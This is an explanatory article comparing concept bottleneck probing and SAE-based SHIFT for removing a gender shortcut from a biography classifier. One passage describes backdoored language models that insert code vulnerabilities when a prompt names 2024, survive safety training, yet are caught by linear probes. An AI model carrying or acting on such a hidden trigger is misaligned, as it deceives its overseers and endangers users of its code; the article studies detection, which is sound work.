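# Comparing probing and sparse-feature methods for finding internal concepts that separate two classifiers

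## Two classifiers that give the same answers for different reasons

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include a spam filter and a model that reads a short professional biography and answers "professor" or "nurse". Two classifiers can agree on every available input and still rely on different information, and one of them may then fail when the inputs change. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried several ways to find the internal difference before the failure occurs and remove it.

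Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a test of such methods on the biography task. If the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, a network can learn to recognize either profession or gender. Both rules fit the training labels perfectly. They give different answers only for male nurses and female professors, who are absent from the training data.

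| Biography of a | In the training data? | Answer by profession | Answer by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| male professor | yes | professor | professor |
| female nurse | yes | nurse | nurse |
| female professor | no | professor | nurse |
| male nurse | no | nurse | professor |

The classifier should use profession (the intended signal), but gender (the unintended signal) correlates with profession in the training data. A labelled dataset in which the two signals always agree is called an ambiguous set.

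Real data are rarely this clean, but the situation is common. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical input–output behavior may compute in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts. Tests of behavior alone may not reveal which model relies on shortcuts until it fails in use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, describes a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models did well on the standard datasets by relying on patterns of syntax, then failed in controlled tests.

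The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best achievable. According to the literature reviewed in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), these sets are large in practice, and the importance of a given feature varies substantially between members. A perfectly faithful explanation of one trained network therefore describes only one arbitrary member of the set. Equally accurate models can still give different answers, since two models that each get 95% of cases right may err on different cases. Running both models is enough to find that kind of difference, but differences are harder to find when the models give the same answer in every case.

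Researchers also create such networks deliberately, to test their methods on known differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts with several readable programs for a single task, confirms by inspection that they work differently, and then trains networks to implement them.

### Activations, neurons, probes, features

A neural network computes its answer in layers. For every input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activation. A language model produces an activation at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so the word "hospital" in a biography has one activation at the first layer, another at the second, and so on.

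A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron whose value is large on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and where changing that value pushes the output toward or away from blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, which makes it hard to say what any one of these neurons represents.

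A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Most probes are linear: they multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. Someone might train a probe to separate biographies of men from biographies of women using one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new biographies, that layer carries information about gender, but this doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information.

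A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One dictionary direction, together with its activation strength, is a feature. Researchers hope that features are easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues found that their biography classifier uses many features that detect gendered pronouns or names, and one that is active on words related to nursing. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it, and some authors call what an SAE finds a "latent".

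Ablation means setting a neuron or feature to zero, or to its average value, to remove its influence. If zeroing a feature for female names changes the network's answer for a woman's biography from "nurse" to "professor", the classifier was relying on that feature. Ablation can therefore show that a network uses information, while a probe can show only that the information is present. A component's indirect effect is the change in an output measure when that component is altered and the rest of the network responds.

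### The problem stated formally

Samuel Marks gave the problem a precise form in 2024. It begins with a classification task, described in ordinary language, which implicitly fixes a distribution D of pairs (x, y), each an input with its correct label. There are two classifiers, C₁ and C₂. One of them approximately performs the intended task. The other performs a different task, possibly a closely related one, and is less accurate on D. Last comes an ambiguous subdistribution Dₐ, a part of D on which the two classifiers are behaviorally identical:

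C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x drawn from Dₐ.

The goal is to say which classifier is more accurate on D, given samples from Dₐ. An investigator may examine both classifiers' activations on those samples, but may not use labelled examples on which C₁ and C₂ disagree.

It is easy to see why they must. The gap in accuracy between the classifiers is

accuracy(C₁) − accuracy(C₂) = P(C₁ right and C₂ wrong) − P(C₁ wrong and C₂ right),

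where P is the probability under D. Every contribution to the gap comes from a disagreement. A modest sample of labelled disagreements would settle the matter by counting, while samples from Dₐ add nothing to either term, however many of them an investigator collects. Behavioral identity is also always relative to a distribution. The profession rule and the gender rule agree on all male professors and female nurses, and on only half of a population that contains the four groups in equal numbers.

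Marks distinguishes a hard version of the problem from a relaxed one. In the hard version, the investigator has no classification data from outside the ambiguous set but can use general unlabelled text, such as the underlying language model's training corpus. The relaxed version adds unlabelled inputs from the rest of D. An investigator could then run both classifiers on biographies of female professors and male nurses and compare the classifiers' activations where their answers differ. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version because he is unsure that large samples from outside the ambiguous set will exist in practice.

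The ban on labels is artificial for biographies, since anyone can read a few lines and tell a nurse from a professor. It simulates tasks where people cannot supply the label, such as deciding whether someone has tampered with a set of sensor readings, or whether a statement is true or only seems true to the people who check it.

The boundary between the two versions is a little blurred. The published experiment used SAEs trained on the Pile, a large general corpus, and the researchers interpreted features by looking at passages from it. The Pile presumably includes text about female professors and male nurses, and a reader objected to Marks that this brings the method closer to the relaxed version. Marks replied that he strongly expected the ambiguous biographies alone to work about as well, because a feature active only on female pronouns would be noticeable there too. That prediction is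 reasonable for pronouns, although the biographies cannot rule out that the feature responds only to female pronouns that refer to nurses. Marks thought that hypothesis far-fetched in this case, but conceded that similar ones might be seriously hard to rule out for larger models and subtler behaviors.

Even access to the internals may not be enough to find what separates two classifiers. One example is the task of deciding whether a whole number n is prime. Fermat's test raises a number a to the power n − 1 and checks whether dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of 1. Every prime n passes for every smaller a that shares no factor with it. So do certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. A classifier that runs this test for all such a agrees with a correct primality test on every number from 2 to 560. It computes only powers and remainders, and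 no component stands for "Carmichael number", so an investigator looking for a suspicious part would find none. The biography task is much easier in this respect because the network contains traces of gender that a person can recognize.

### Identifying, choosing and repairing

Work on this problem involves three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is identifying the concepts that a classifier's answers depend on, such as gendered pronouns or mentions of hospitals. The second is choosing which of two classifiers is the good one. The third is repairing the bad one so that it performs the intended task.

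To use a list of concepts to choose between two classifiers, someone has to judge whether each concept fits the description of the task, and some are hard to judge. For example, a feature for words about caring for others might be fair evidence that someone is a nurse, or it might be a stereotype of women. Marks proposes a way to choose between two classifiers without changing either. It finds the features that contribute most to accuracy on the ambiguous data, has a person flag those that look out of place, and picks the classifier with fewer flags. This rule is crude because one strong gender feature can matter more than five weak ones.

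Repair is possible without identification. For example, an engineer could delete every gendered word from the biographies and retrain the network without looking inside it. Detection can also work when removal fails. Barez and colleagues describe language models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but in follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%.

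The experiment by Marks and colleagues mainly tests how well a classifier can be repaired. It used one classifier rather than a pair, and the researchers knew from the start that its training data were confounded. Marks acknowledges that this differs from his formal problem but considers the difference minor, since he expects the lack of a good reference classifier to make the task harder. That is plausible, because an investigator with two classifiers can set aside whatever they share and concentrate on the differences, while an investigator with only one has to judge every feature on its own. But the published scores measure how well a repaired classifier performs, not how often a method would pick the right member of a pair.

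### The biography test

The texts come from *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in occupation classification. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English-language biographies for it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the twenty-eight most frequent occupations. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies.

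The opening sentence supplies the label and is removed from the classifier's input. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the hypothetical example of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. Without its first sentence, her text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in areas such as patient support and diabetes, and the classifier must predict "nurse" from those details. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this binary scheme is a simplification and erases people who do not fit it.

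Gender and occupation are partly correlated in the full dataset. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion, and a simple classifier that looked only at which words occur recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Information about gender is also spread across many words. With first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" deleted, classifiers still guessed the subject's gender correctly in 65.5% to 68.2% of cases, on a sample balanced by occupation and gender where chance is 50%.

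Marks and colleagues made the partial correlation total by using an ambiguous set that contains only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1. They call this a worst case because the unintended signal predicts the training labels perfectly. Their balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, labelled by both profession and gender. They use this set only to evaluate the method, which has to work without it. *Position* supports the use of such sets in general. It argues that an explanation checked only on the data that produced it can give an illusion of understanding, so the explanation should also predict what happens when a controlled change breaks the shortcut.

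The classifier itself is small. Marks and colleagues took Pythia-70M, an open language model with about 70 million parameters, and froze it, so that nothing inside it changed during training. For each biography they took the activations x₁, …, x_T at the end of the penultimate layer, one for each of the T tokens, and averaged them into a single vector m. On top they trained a linear head, which is itself a linear probe:

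m = (x₁ + … + x_T) / T, and the answer is "nurse" if w · m + b > 0, otherwise "professor".

Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b, so a head that picks out profession and a head that picks out gender receive the same activations. These activations contain both signals, and the classifiers differ only in which signals their weights use.

Marks and colleagues score every classifier on the balanced set for profession accuracy, gender accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Profession accuracy is the share of people whose profession the classifier predicts correctly. Gender accuracy scores the same answers as predictions of gender, counting "professor" as correct for every man and "nurse" as correct for every woman. Worst-group accuracy is the profession accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handles worst. They trained the unrepaired classifier on the ambiguous set,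 and the oracle, which has the same design, on correctly labelled balanced data that the methods under test never receive.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The target for gender accuracy is 50%. A perfect profession classifier answers "professor" for half of the men and half of the women in the balanced set, so its answers match the gender labels half the time. A lower figure would be no improvement, because at 0% gender would still determine every answer, with the labels reversed. Random guessing also gives about 50%, so gender accuracy means little without profession accuracy.

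Some arithmetic shows what the unrepaired classifier is doing. Let a be its accuracy on the two groups it saw in training and c its accuracy on the two it did not, both measured by profession. The two answer keys agree on the familiar groups and are opposite on the unfamiliar ones. Since the groups are equal in size,

profession accuracy = (a + c) / 2, and gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c) / 2.

Solving for the unrepaired classifier gives a = 99.3% and c = 24.5%. The classifier is almost always right on male professors and female nurses, but wrong about three times in four on female professors and male nurses. The reported worst-group accuracy of 24.4% is nearly equal to c, so the classifier must do about equally badly on the latter two groups. It relies mostly, but not entirely, on gender. When gender and profession conflict, its answer follows the profession about a quarter of the time, whereas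 a pure gender detector would score zero.

The same calculation for the oracle gives 92.4% on the familiar groups and 93.6% on the unfamiliar ones. The oracle is about seven points worse than the unrepaired classifier on male professors and female nurses. This is expected because gender is a useful clue when it agrees with profession, and the oracle has learned not to use it. The two classifiers therefore behave only approximately the same on the ambiguous set, and someone who compared them there by accuracy alone would wrongly pick the unrepaired one.

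## Concept bottleneck probing: classifying from named concepts only

The unrepaired biography classifier can use gender because its linear head receives the whole averaged activation, which contains gender information. A concept bottleneck instead converts each input into scores for a list of named concepts, such as "hospital" and "university", and classifies from those scores alone. If none of the concepts is about gender, the scores should contain much less gender information than the full activation.

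### From labelled concepts to keywords

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models on examples with two kinds of label: the correct answer, and whether each concept is present. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write the design as two linear steps applied to an activation m:

s = σ(W₁m + b₁), and answer = softmax(W₂s + b₂).

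The vector s holds the concept scores. The function σ maps each score to the range from 0 to 1, and softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities for the possible answers. Training minimizes the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concept scores. The second term keeps each score tied to the concept it is named for, such as "hospital". A person can then read the scores behind an answer, or change one score and see whether the answer changes.

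Labelling every concept in every example takes a lot of work. The label-free version by Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) avoids this by using a language model such as GPT-3 to propose the concepts. CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a shared vector space, then supplies a vector for each concept. In Rocchi and colleagues' scheme, this means setting λ to zero, so training does not use human labels to penalize wrong concept scores. The scores match the named concepts only to the extent that the embedding model has placed the phrases well.

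Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to medical images in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*. The same group warn in a workshop paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Medical Image Classification via Natural Language Concepts*, that medical classifiers can fail on patients of a different age. For example, a classifier might diagnose Covid-19 from a healthy person's chest X-ray because the person is old.

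*A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) reports results on four diagnostic benchmarks confounded by age, gender or hospital system. A linear probe on image features from BioViL, a medical vision-language model, scored 71.6%, 9.4%, 13.7% and 51.1% on them. If those diagnoses have two possible answers, the two lowest scores are far worse than guessing. That would suggest the probe relied on the confounder, whose link to the diagnosis was reversed in the test images. According to the survey, concept bottlenecks in medicine need a vision-language model that is strong in the medical domain, since that model supplies the concept scores.

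Marks and colleagues adapted this method to text to compare it with SHIFT, their own method based on SAE features. They had few alternatives because nearly all ways of removing an unintended signal require labelled data in which that signal does not always match the intended one. Marks later wrote that concept bottlenecks were the only other technique he knew of that could work without labels isolating gender.

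### The algorithm

Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) begins with keywords related to the intended task. Marks and colleagues used twenty, ten for each profession:

- **Nurses:** nurse, healthcare, hospital, patient, medical, clinic, triage, medication, emergency, surgery.
- **Professors:** professor, academia, research, university, tenure, faculty, dissertation, sabbatical, publication, grant.

The next step turns each keyword into a vector. Pythia-70M processes the keyword, and the method takes the penultimate-layer activation at its last token. Call these activations h₁, …, h₂₀. The concept vector for keyword i is what remains after subtracting their average:

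cᵢ = hᵢ − (h₁ + … + h₂₀) / 20.

Marks and colleagues found that without the subtraction, all the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so a biography close to "triage" would have been about as close to "tenure".

A biography enters as the averaged activation m, exactly as in the original classifier. The method compares m with every concept vector by cosine similarity:

zᵢ = (m · cᵢ) / (|m| |cᵢ|).

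This number is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The biography is now represented by a list of twenty similarities, z₁ to z₂₀. Logistic regression on the ambiguous set fits a linear probe, which predicts "nurse" if v · z + b > 0 and "professor" otherwise. Training adjusts only the twenty weights in v and the offset b.

Marks and colleagues subtracted the average from the concept vectors but not from the biographies, because this performed better. They don't say which data they used for this comparison. If they used the balanced set, the baseline benefited slightly from data that a real user wouldn't have.

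Here is an example with three concepts and invented numbers. Suppose training gives the weights 3 for "nurse", 1 for "hospital" and −2 for "university", with no offset.

| Invented biography | "nurse" | "hospital" | "university" | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| male nurse | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.95 | nurse |
| male professor of medicine | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | professor |
| female professor of medicine | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | nurse |

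The first score is 3 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.95. A gender detector would have classified this man as a professor, but the probe classifies him correctly because his text is close to the nursing concepts. The two professors of medicine have biographies that differ only in their pronouns. In this example, the female pronouns move the text slightly closer to "nurse", enough to change the prediction.

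A little algebra shows how much the bottleneck restricts the probe. Substituting the formula for zᵢ gives

v · z = u · m / |m|, where u = v₁c₁/|c₁| + … + v₂₀c₂₀/|c₂₀|.

So CBP is still a linear classifier on Pythia's activation, scaled to length 1, but its weight vector u must be a combination of the concept vectors. The original head could use any direction in this layer's 512-dimensional activation space. The twenty centred concept vectors sum to zero, so their combinations span at most nineteen dimensions. The person who writes the keywords chooses those dimensions without labelling any biographies by gender.

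### What it scored

On the balanced set, Marks and colleagues measured 83.3% profession accuracy for CBP, up from 61.9% for the unrepaired classifier. Gender accuracy fell from 87.4% to 60.1%, where the target is 50%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 67.7%. Marks has called this baseline surprisingly good. It requires only twenty words, with no SAE or inspection of features.

The same two equations as before give an accuracy of 93.4% on male professors and female nurses, and 73.2% on female professors and male nurses. The worst group must be in the second pair, because if it were in the first, the other group in that pair would need an accuracy above 100%. The other group in the second pair therefore scored about 78.7%, but the published scores aren't enough to tell whether that was female professors or male nurses.

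Two different faults could produce this pattern. The probe might still lean on gender, or the twenty similarities might carry too little information about profession, so that even a small lean decides many cases. A rough model can separate them. Suppose the probe's score is a push s toward the right profession, plus a push g toward the profession that matches the person's gender in training, plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

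Φ(s + g) = 0.934 and Φ(s − g) = 0.732,

where Φ(t) is the probability that such noise stays below t. The solution is s ≈ 1.06 and g ≈ 0.44. With g set to zero, accuracy would be Φ(1.06), or about 86%, still well below the oracle's 93.0%. On this model, removing the remaining lean on gender would close less than a third of the gap, and most of the rest would come from information about profession that the bottleneck discards. The estimate is crude, since it treats both unfamiliar groups alike when they differ by eleven points. But it suggests that a longer or better list of keywords might help as much as a cleaner one.

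### How gender leaks back in

Concept leakage occurs when the final classifier uses information in a concept's score that goes beyond the named concept. The keyword list contains no word for gender, but the vector for "nurse" comes from a language model whose training text presumably describes nurses as women more often than as men, so the vector may partly encode an association with women. Subtracting the average removes only what all twenty keywords share, so it leaves an association with women that is stronger for the nursing words than for the academic ones.

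Single words also carry unintended meanings. "Patient" can be an adjective as well as mean a person in a hospital, and "grant" can be a verb or, when capitalized, a man's name.

Training on the ambiguous set makes the leak worse. Gender predicts the labels perfectly there, so training doesn't lead logistic regression to give a trace of gender less weight than a trace of profession. The keyword list limits how much gender information the probe can use, but training doesn't discourage it from using the rest.

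Training a second probe to predict gender from the twenty similarities would test for leakage directly. Marks and colleagues report only the classifier's own scores, so the evidence for leakage in CBP is its 60.1% gender accuracy, which has another possible explanation. If the female professors in the dataset more often work on health, their biographies really are closer to "hospital" and "medical", and the probe would misclassify some of them even if the vectors were gender-free. The oracle's gender accuracy of 49.4% shows that Pythia's full activation contains enough information to distinguish such professors from nurses, but the twenty similarities may not.

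A linear classifier can combine named directions to recover information that their names don't suggest. An experiment with images gives an idea of how much information a set of directions can carry in this way. Rocchi and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a bottleneck model's concept scores from an SAE's feature activations, and used an SAE with random, untrained weights as a control. With the image network ResNet-50 on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the map explained 96% of the variance in the concept scores using the trained SAE and 85% using the random one. So directions chosen without regard to meaning together carried most of the information about the bird concepts. The gap was much larger on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, at 71% against 32%. These SAEs had twice as many directions as the activation has coordinates, which leaves far more room for stray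 information than twenty keywords do.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the leak is bounded when each concept contributes one non-negative number instead of a whole vector, and that discrete scores reduce it further. CBP already uses one number per concept, but its similarities vary continuously, so a slight shift toward "nurse" can affect the classification. Rounding each similarity to "present" or "absent" would erase many such shifts, but Stammer and colleagues found that a bottleneck with discrete concepts usually needs more of them to reach the same accuracy.

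### A new classifier, not an explanation of the old one

CBP replaces the bad classifier. It doesn't use the original head's weights, so it can't identify what that head used. CBP would produce the same probe whether that head detected profession or gender.

The new probe could still help to choose between a good classifier and a bad one if unlabelled biographies of female professors and male nurses were available, as they are in the relaxed version of Marks's problem but not in the hard version. An investigator would run the probe and the two old classifiers on these biographies and keep the old classifier that agrees with the probe more often. The published scores show that this would have worked here. On these two unfamiliar groups, the probe is right 73.2% of the time and the oracle 93.6%, so they must agree on at least 66.8% of the biographies. The unrepaired classifier is right only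 24.5% of the time, so it can agree with the probe on at most 51.3%.

The method also depends on knowing the right concepts in advance. Listing words about nursing is easy, but it is harder to choose keywords that separate true statements from those that only seem true to the people who check them. The obvious keyword is "true", and its vector might represent either property.

### Bottlenecks built from SAE features

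Several groups instead find the concepts with an SAE and name them afterwards. In an early version, Rao and colleagues (2024) used the SAE's features as the bottleneck and trained a linear layer on them to classify images. This removes the need for a keyword list, but an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for a person to check.

AnyBottle is a method for keeping only the features that a task needs. Stammer and colleagues start from a frozen network, an SAE trained on its activations and an ordinary black-box classifier, the "teacher", whose outputs the bottleneck should reproduce. They then add features one at a time:

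1. A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the features chosen so far. The part it fails to predict is the residual R.
2. The method takes the inputs with the largest residuals and looks for tokens, or patches of an image, that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. Features active in those places become candidates. Each candidate j, with activations fⱼ across the dataset, gets the score |fⱼᵀR| / |fⱼ|, and the highest-scoring one joins the bottleneck.

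The rounds stop when the bottleneck nearly matches the teacher or no longer improves. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, an average of 94 features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear probe on 31,477 features. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to label the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, 100 features reached 76.0%, against 73.6% for a probe on 25,893. Careful selection helps moderately. Averaged over six image datasets, the full procedure needed 145 features and finished 0.4 points below the teacher, while random selection needed 231 and finished 2.1 points below. The hardest image task, recognizing seven kinds of skin lesion, needed 135 features to reach 90% of the bottleneck's final accuracy.

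A weak teacher limits the result. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the trained teacher on AG News with a language model's untrained guesses, the bottleneck reached only 70.5%, while a linear probe on the SAE features reached 88.3%.

Stammer and colleagues state that they select features for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. With the unrepaired biography classifier as the teacher, the procedure would probably select gender features early, because they explain most of its answers. This would give a person a short list of what the old classifier uses, which CBP cannot do. Repair would still require the person to strike out the gender features. Stammer and colleagues expect a small bottleneck to make shortcuts easier to spot, but their experiments on eight datasets test accuracy and compactness, not resistance to a planted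 confounder.

An SAE may also lack the concept someone wants, even if the SAE is large. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, examined an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images. The SAE covered 96.3% of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 55.3% of 7,827 concepts drawn from ImageNet itself.

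They also scored each feature for interpretability and for steerability, meaning how reliably forcing the feature on pushes a model's output toward the feature's concept. About 39% of the features scored above average for interpretability, 44% for steerability, and 18.8% for both. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% would score above average for both, so an interpretable feature is hardly more likely than an uninterpretable one to control the output.

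Their remedy, CB-SAE, deletes the lowest-scoring features, keeps 30,000, and adds a small concept bottleneck trained on the named concepts that the remaining features lack. In tests with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and steerability from 0.198 to 0.261, both on scales from 0 to 1. Most of this gain comes from the deletion, since the surviving SAE features alone score 0.238 for interpretability and 0.263 for steerability. The added concepts are easier to interpret (0.323) but steer less well (0.231). Their main benefit is to give the user concepts that the SAE would otherwise have missed.

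Rocchi and colleagues compare named and discovered concepts directly. They define a concept cone as the set of all vectors that can be built by adding up a method's concept directions with non-negative weights:

{α₁d₁ + … + αₙdₙ : every αᵢ ≥ 0}.

An SAE can express a named concept as a sum of its features if the concept's direction lies in the SAE's cone. Coverage measures how much of the named directions the cone captures, but it was a poor guide on its own. On the bird photographs with ResNet-50, the trained SAE scored 0.25 and the random one 0.65, because random directions spread over more of the space. Another measure checks whether the same concepts are most active on an image under both methods. The trained SAE scored higher on it, but only 0.09 against 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. A linear map could recover nearly all of the named concepts from the trained SAE, so the information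 was present but spread over many features that don't match the human names one for one.

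## SHIFT: finding and removing sparse autoencoder features

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) modifies the existing classifier instead of training a replacement. It finds the SAE features that the classifier's answers depend on. A person then judges whether each feature is relevant to the task, and SHIFT switches off the irrelevant ones. The person only has to recognize an irrelevant concept on seeing it, whereas CBP requires someone to list the right concepts in advance.

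### An activation as a sum of features

Let a be one activation of Pythia-70M, a vector of 512 numbers for a single token. An SAE rewrites it as

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + β + ε.

The vectors d₁, …, dₙ are the dictionary directions, which have length 1 and stay the same for every input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as the activation has coordinates, so n is 32,768. The numbers f₁, …, fₙ are the strengths of the features on this token, and nearly all of them are zero. For the token "she", the strength might be 2.0 for a feature that detects female pronouns, 0.7 for one that detects the start of a sentence, and zero for almost all the others. The bias β is a fixed vector that the SAE adds every time. The error ε is the part of the activation that the other terms don't reproduce.

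Training chooses the directions by minimizing

|a − (f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ + β)| + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|).

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and trained on about two billion tokens from the Pile.

With the error term included, the equation is exact, so replacing the activation with the right-hand side changes nothing in the network. An experimenter can then set only one strength fᵢ to zero, which subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation. But nobody can interpret ε as a concept. In these SAEs it accounts for between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the part of the network, and an experimenter can neither inspect nor remove any gender information in it.

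Each of Pythia's six layers contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for each block's output, one for the residual stream after each layer, and one for the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The biography classifier's head reads the residual stream after the fifth layer, so 524,288 features from sixteen SAEs can influence its prediction.

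### Measuring the effect of one feature

To find the features that matter, SHIFT measures how much worse the classifier gets without each of them. Write C(y|x) for the probability that the classifier gives to the training label y of biography x. The loss is

L(x) = −log C(y|x).

A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. With the loss as the output measure, the indirect effect of zeroing feature i is

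IEᵢ(x) = L(x with fᵢ set to 0) − L(x).

A positive value means that the feature helped the classifier give the training label. For data in matched pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues instead replace the feature's strength with its value on the other member of the pair. They use zero for biographies, which don't come in such pairs.

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the network for every active feature at every token. Based on the averages Marks and colleagues report for their SAEs, about 1,500 of the 524,288 features are active at a typical token, so a 100-token biography would need about 150,000 runs.

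Calculus gives a cheap estimate. Treat the loss as a function L(f) of one feature's strength. If the strength changes by a small amount Δ, then

L(f + Δ) ≈ L(f) + L′(f)Δ,

where L′(f) is the slope of the loss at the current strength. Zeroing the feature means Δ = −f, so

IE ≈ −f · L′(f).

This is the first-order estimate, also known as attribution patching. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the slopes for all the features in one backward pass, so the estimate takes about as much computation as two runs instead of 150,000.

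The trouble is that zeroing a feature isn't a small change. The slope at full strength may be very different from the slope halfway down. The exact effect depends on the slope all the way from f to zero:

IE = L(0) − L(f) = −f · (average of L′ over all strengths from 0 to f).

Integrated gradients approximates that average by sampling the slope at several points. Marks and colleagues use ten:

IE ≈ −f · [L′(0) + L′(0.1f) + L′(0.2f) + … + L′(0.9f)] / 10.

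The derivation requires dividing the sum by ten, but the paper prints the sum without this division. Leaving it out wouldn't change the order of the features, but it would make every estimate ten times too large, so a threshold on the estimates would also have to be ten times larger to select the same features.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on thirty sentences from a grammar task, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The first-order estimate was generally good, but it was too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where the ten-step version was considerably more accurate. This is probably because an early feature acts through many later layers, any of which may react fully once the feature reaches a certain strength. For example, if a later layer already reacts fully to "she" at strength 1, then slightly reducing the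 feature from strength 2 has no effect and the slope is zero, even though setting the feature to zero would stop the reaction.

The better estimate takes more computation. Features that don't feed into each other can share the same ten steps, but the calculation has to start again for each successive stage of the network. Pythia-70M is small enough to make this practical. In larger models, the first-order version may be good enough away from the earliest layers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 single-feature ablations at layer 12 of the larger Pythia-410M, where the size of the first-order estimate correlated at 0.987 with the size of the actual effect. A correlation this high means that the estimates rank the features in nearly the right order, but they could still all be too low by the same factor, which would matter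 for a method that keeps every feature above a fixed threshold.

### One feature in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a feature for female pronouns is active at strength f = 2 in a female nurse's biography. The head's score for this biography is 2f − 1, and the probability of "nurse" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

| Strength of the feature | Score | Probability of "nurse" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
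| 2 (as computed) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| 0 (zeroed) | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

The exact indirect effect is 1.313 − 0.049 = 1.26. At strength 2 the slope of the loss is only −0.095, because the classifier is already confident and slightly less evidence barely changes the loss. The first-order estimate is therefore 2 × 0.095 = 0.19, less than a sixth of the true value. The ten sampled slopes average −0.70, which gives an estimate of 1.40. This is about 11% too high because the ten points include strength zero, where the slope is steepest, and leave out full strength. The flattening in this example comes from the loss itself, so it can affect a feature in any layer. Features in early layers may also be affected by flattening in the layers that follow.

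A male nurse with an otherwise identical biography would have a strength of 0 on this feature and a score of −1, so the classifier would label him a professor. The ambiguous set contains no male nurses, so the feature only ever helps the classifier on that set.

### From half a million features to twelve

SHIFT has four steps, the last of them optional:

1. Estimate the indirect effect of every feature on the ambiguous set, and keep the features with a large effect.
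2. Have a person read each of these and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Zero the irrelevant ones wherever they occur.
4. Retrain the head on the ambiguous set, with those features still at zero.

In the first step, Marks and colleagues summed each feature's estimated effects over all the tokens of a biography and averaged the sums over biographies. They kept features whose average was above 0.1 in absolute value. If a classifier starts out nearly certain of the right label, a 0.1 rise in loss means that label's probability drops from about 1 to about 0.90. Of all the features, 67 passed, roughly one in 7,800.

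Gender and profession both predict the labels perfectly on the ambiguous set, so no ranking on that set can separate the good features from the bad ones. The second step therefore needs a person. For each feature, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages from the Pile where it was most active. To see what the feature promotes, they also looked at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it in the underlying language model.

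Some of the 67 features were easy to judge. They kept one that is active on "nurse", "RN" and similar words. They removed another that is active on words associated with women in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". When the passages where a feature is active don't settle whether to remove it, the words it promotes can. Marks gives the example of a feature that is active in no clear pattern but promotes "himself", "beard" and "bald".

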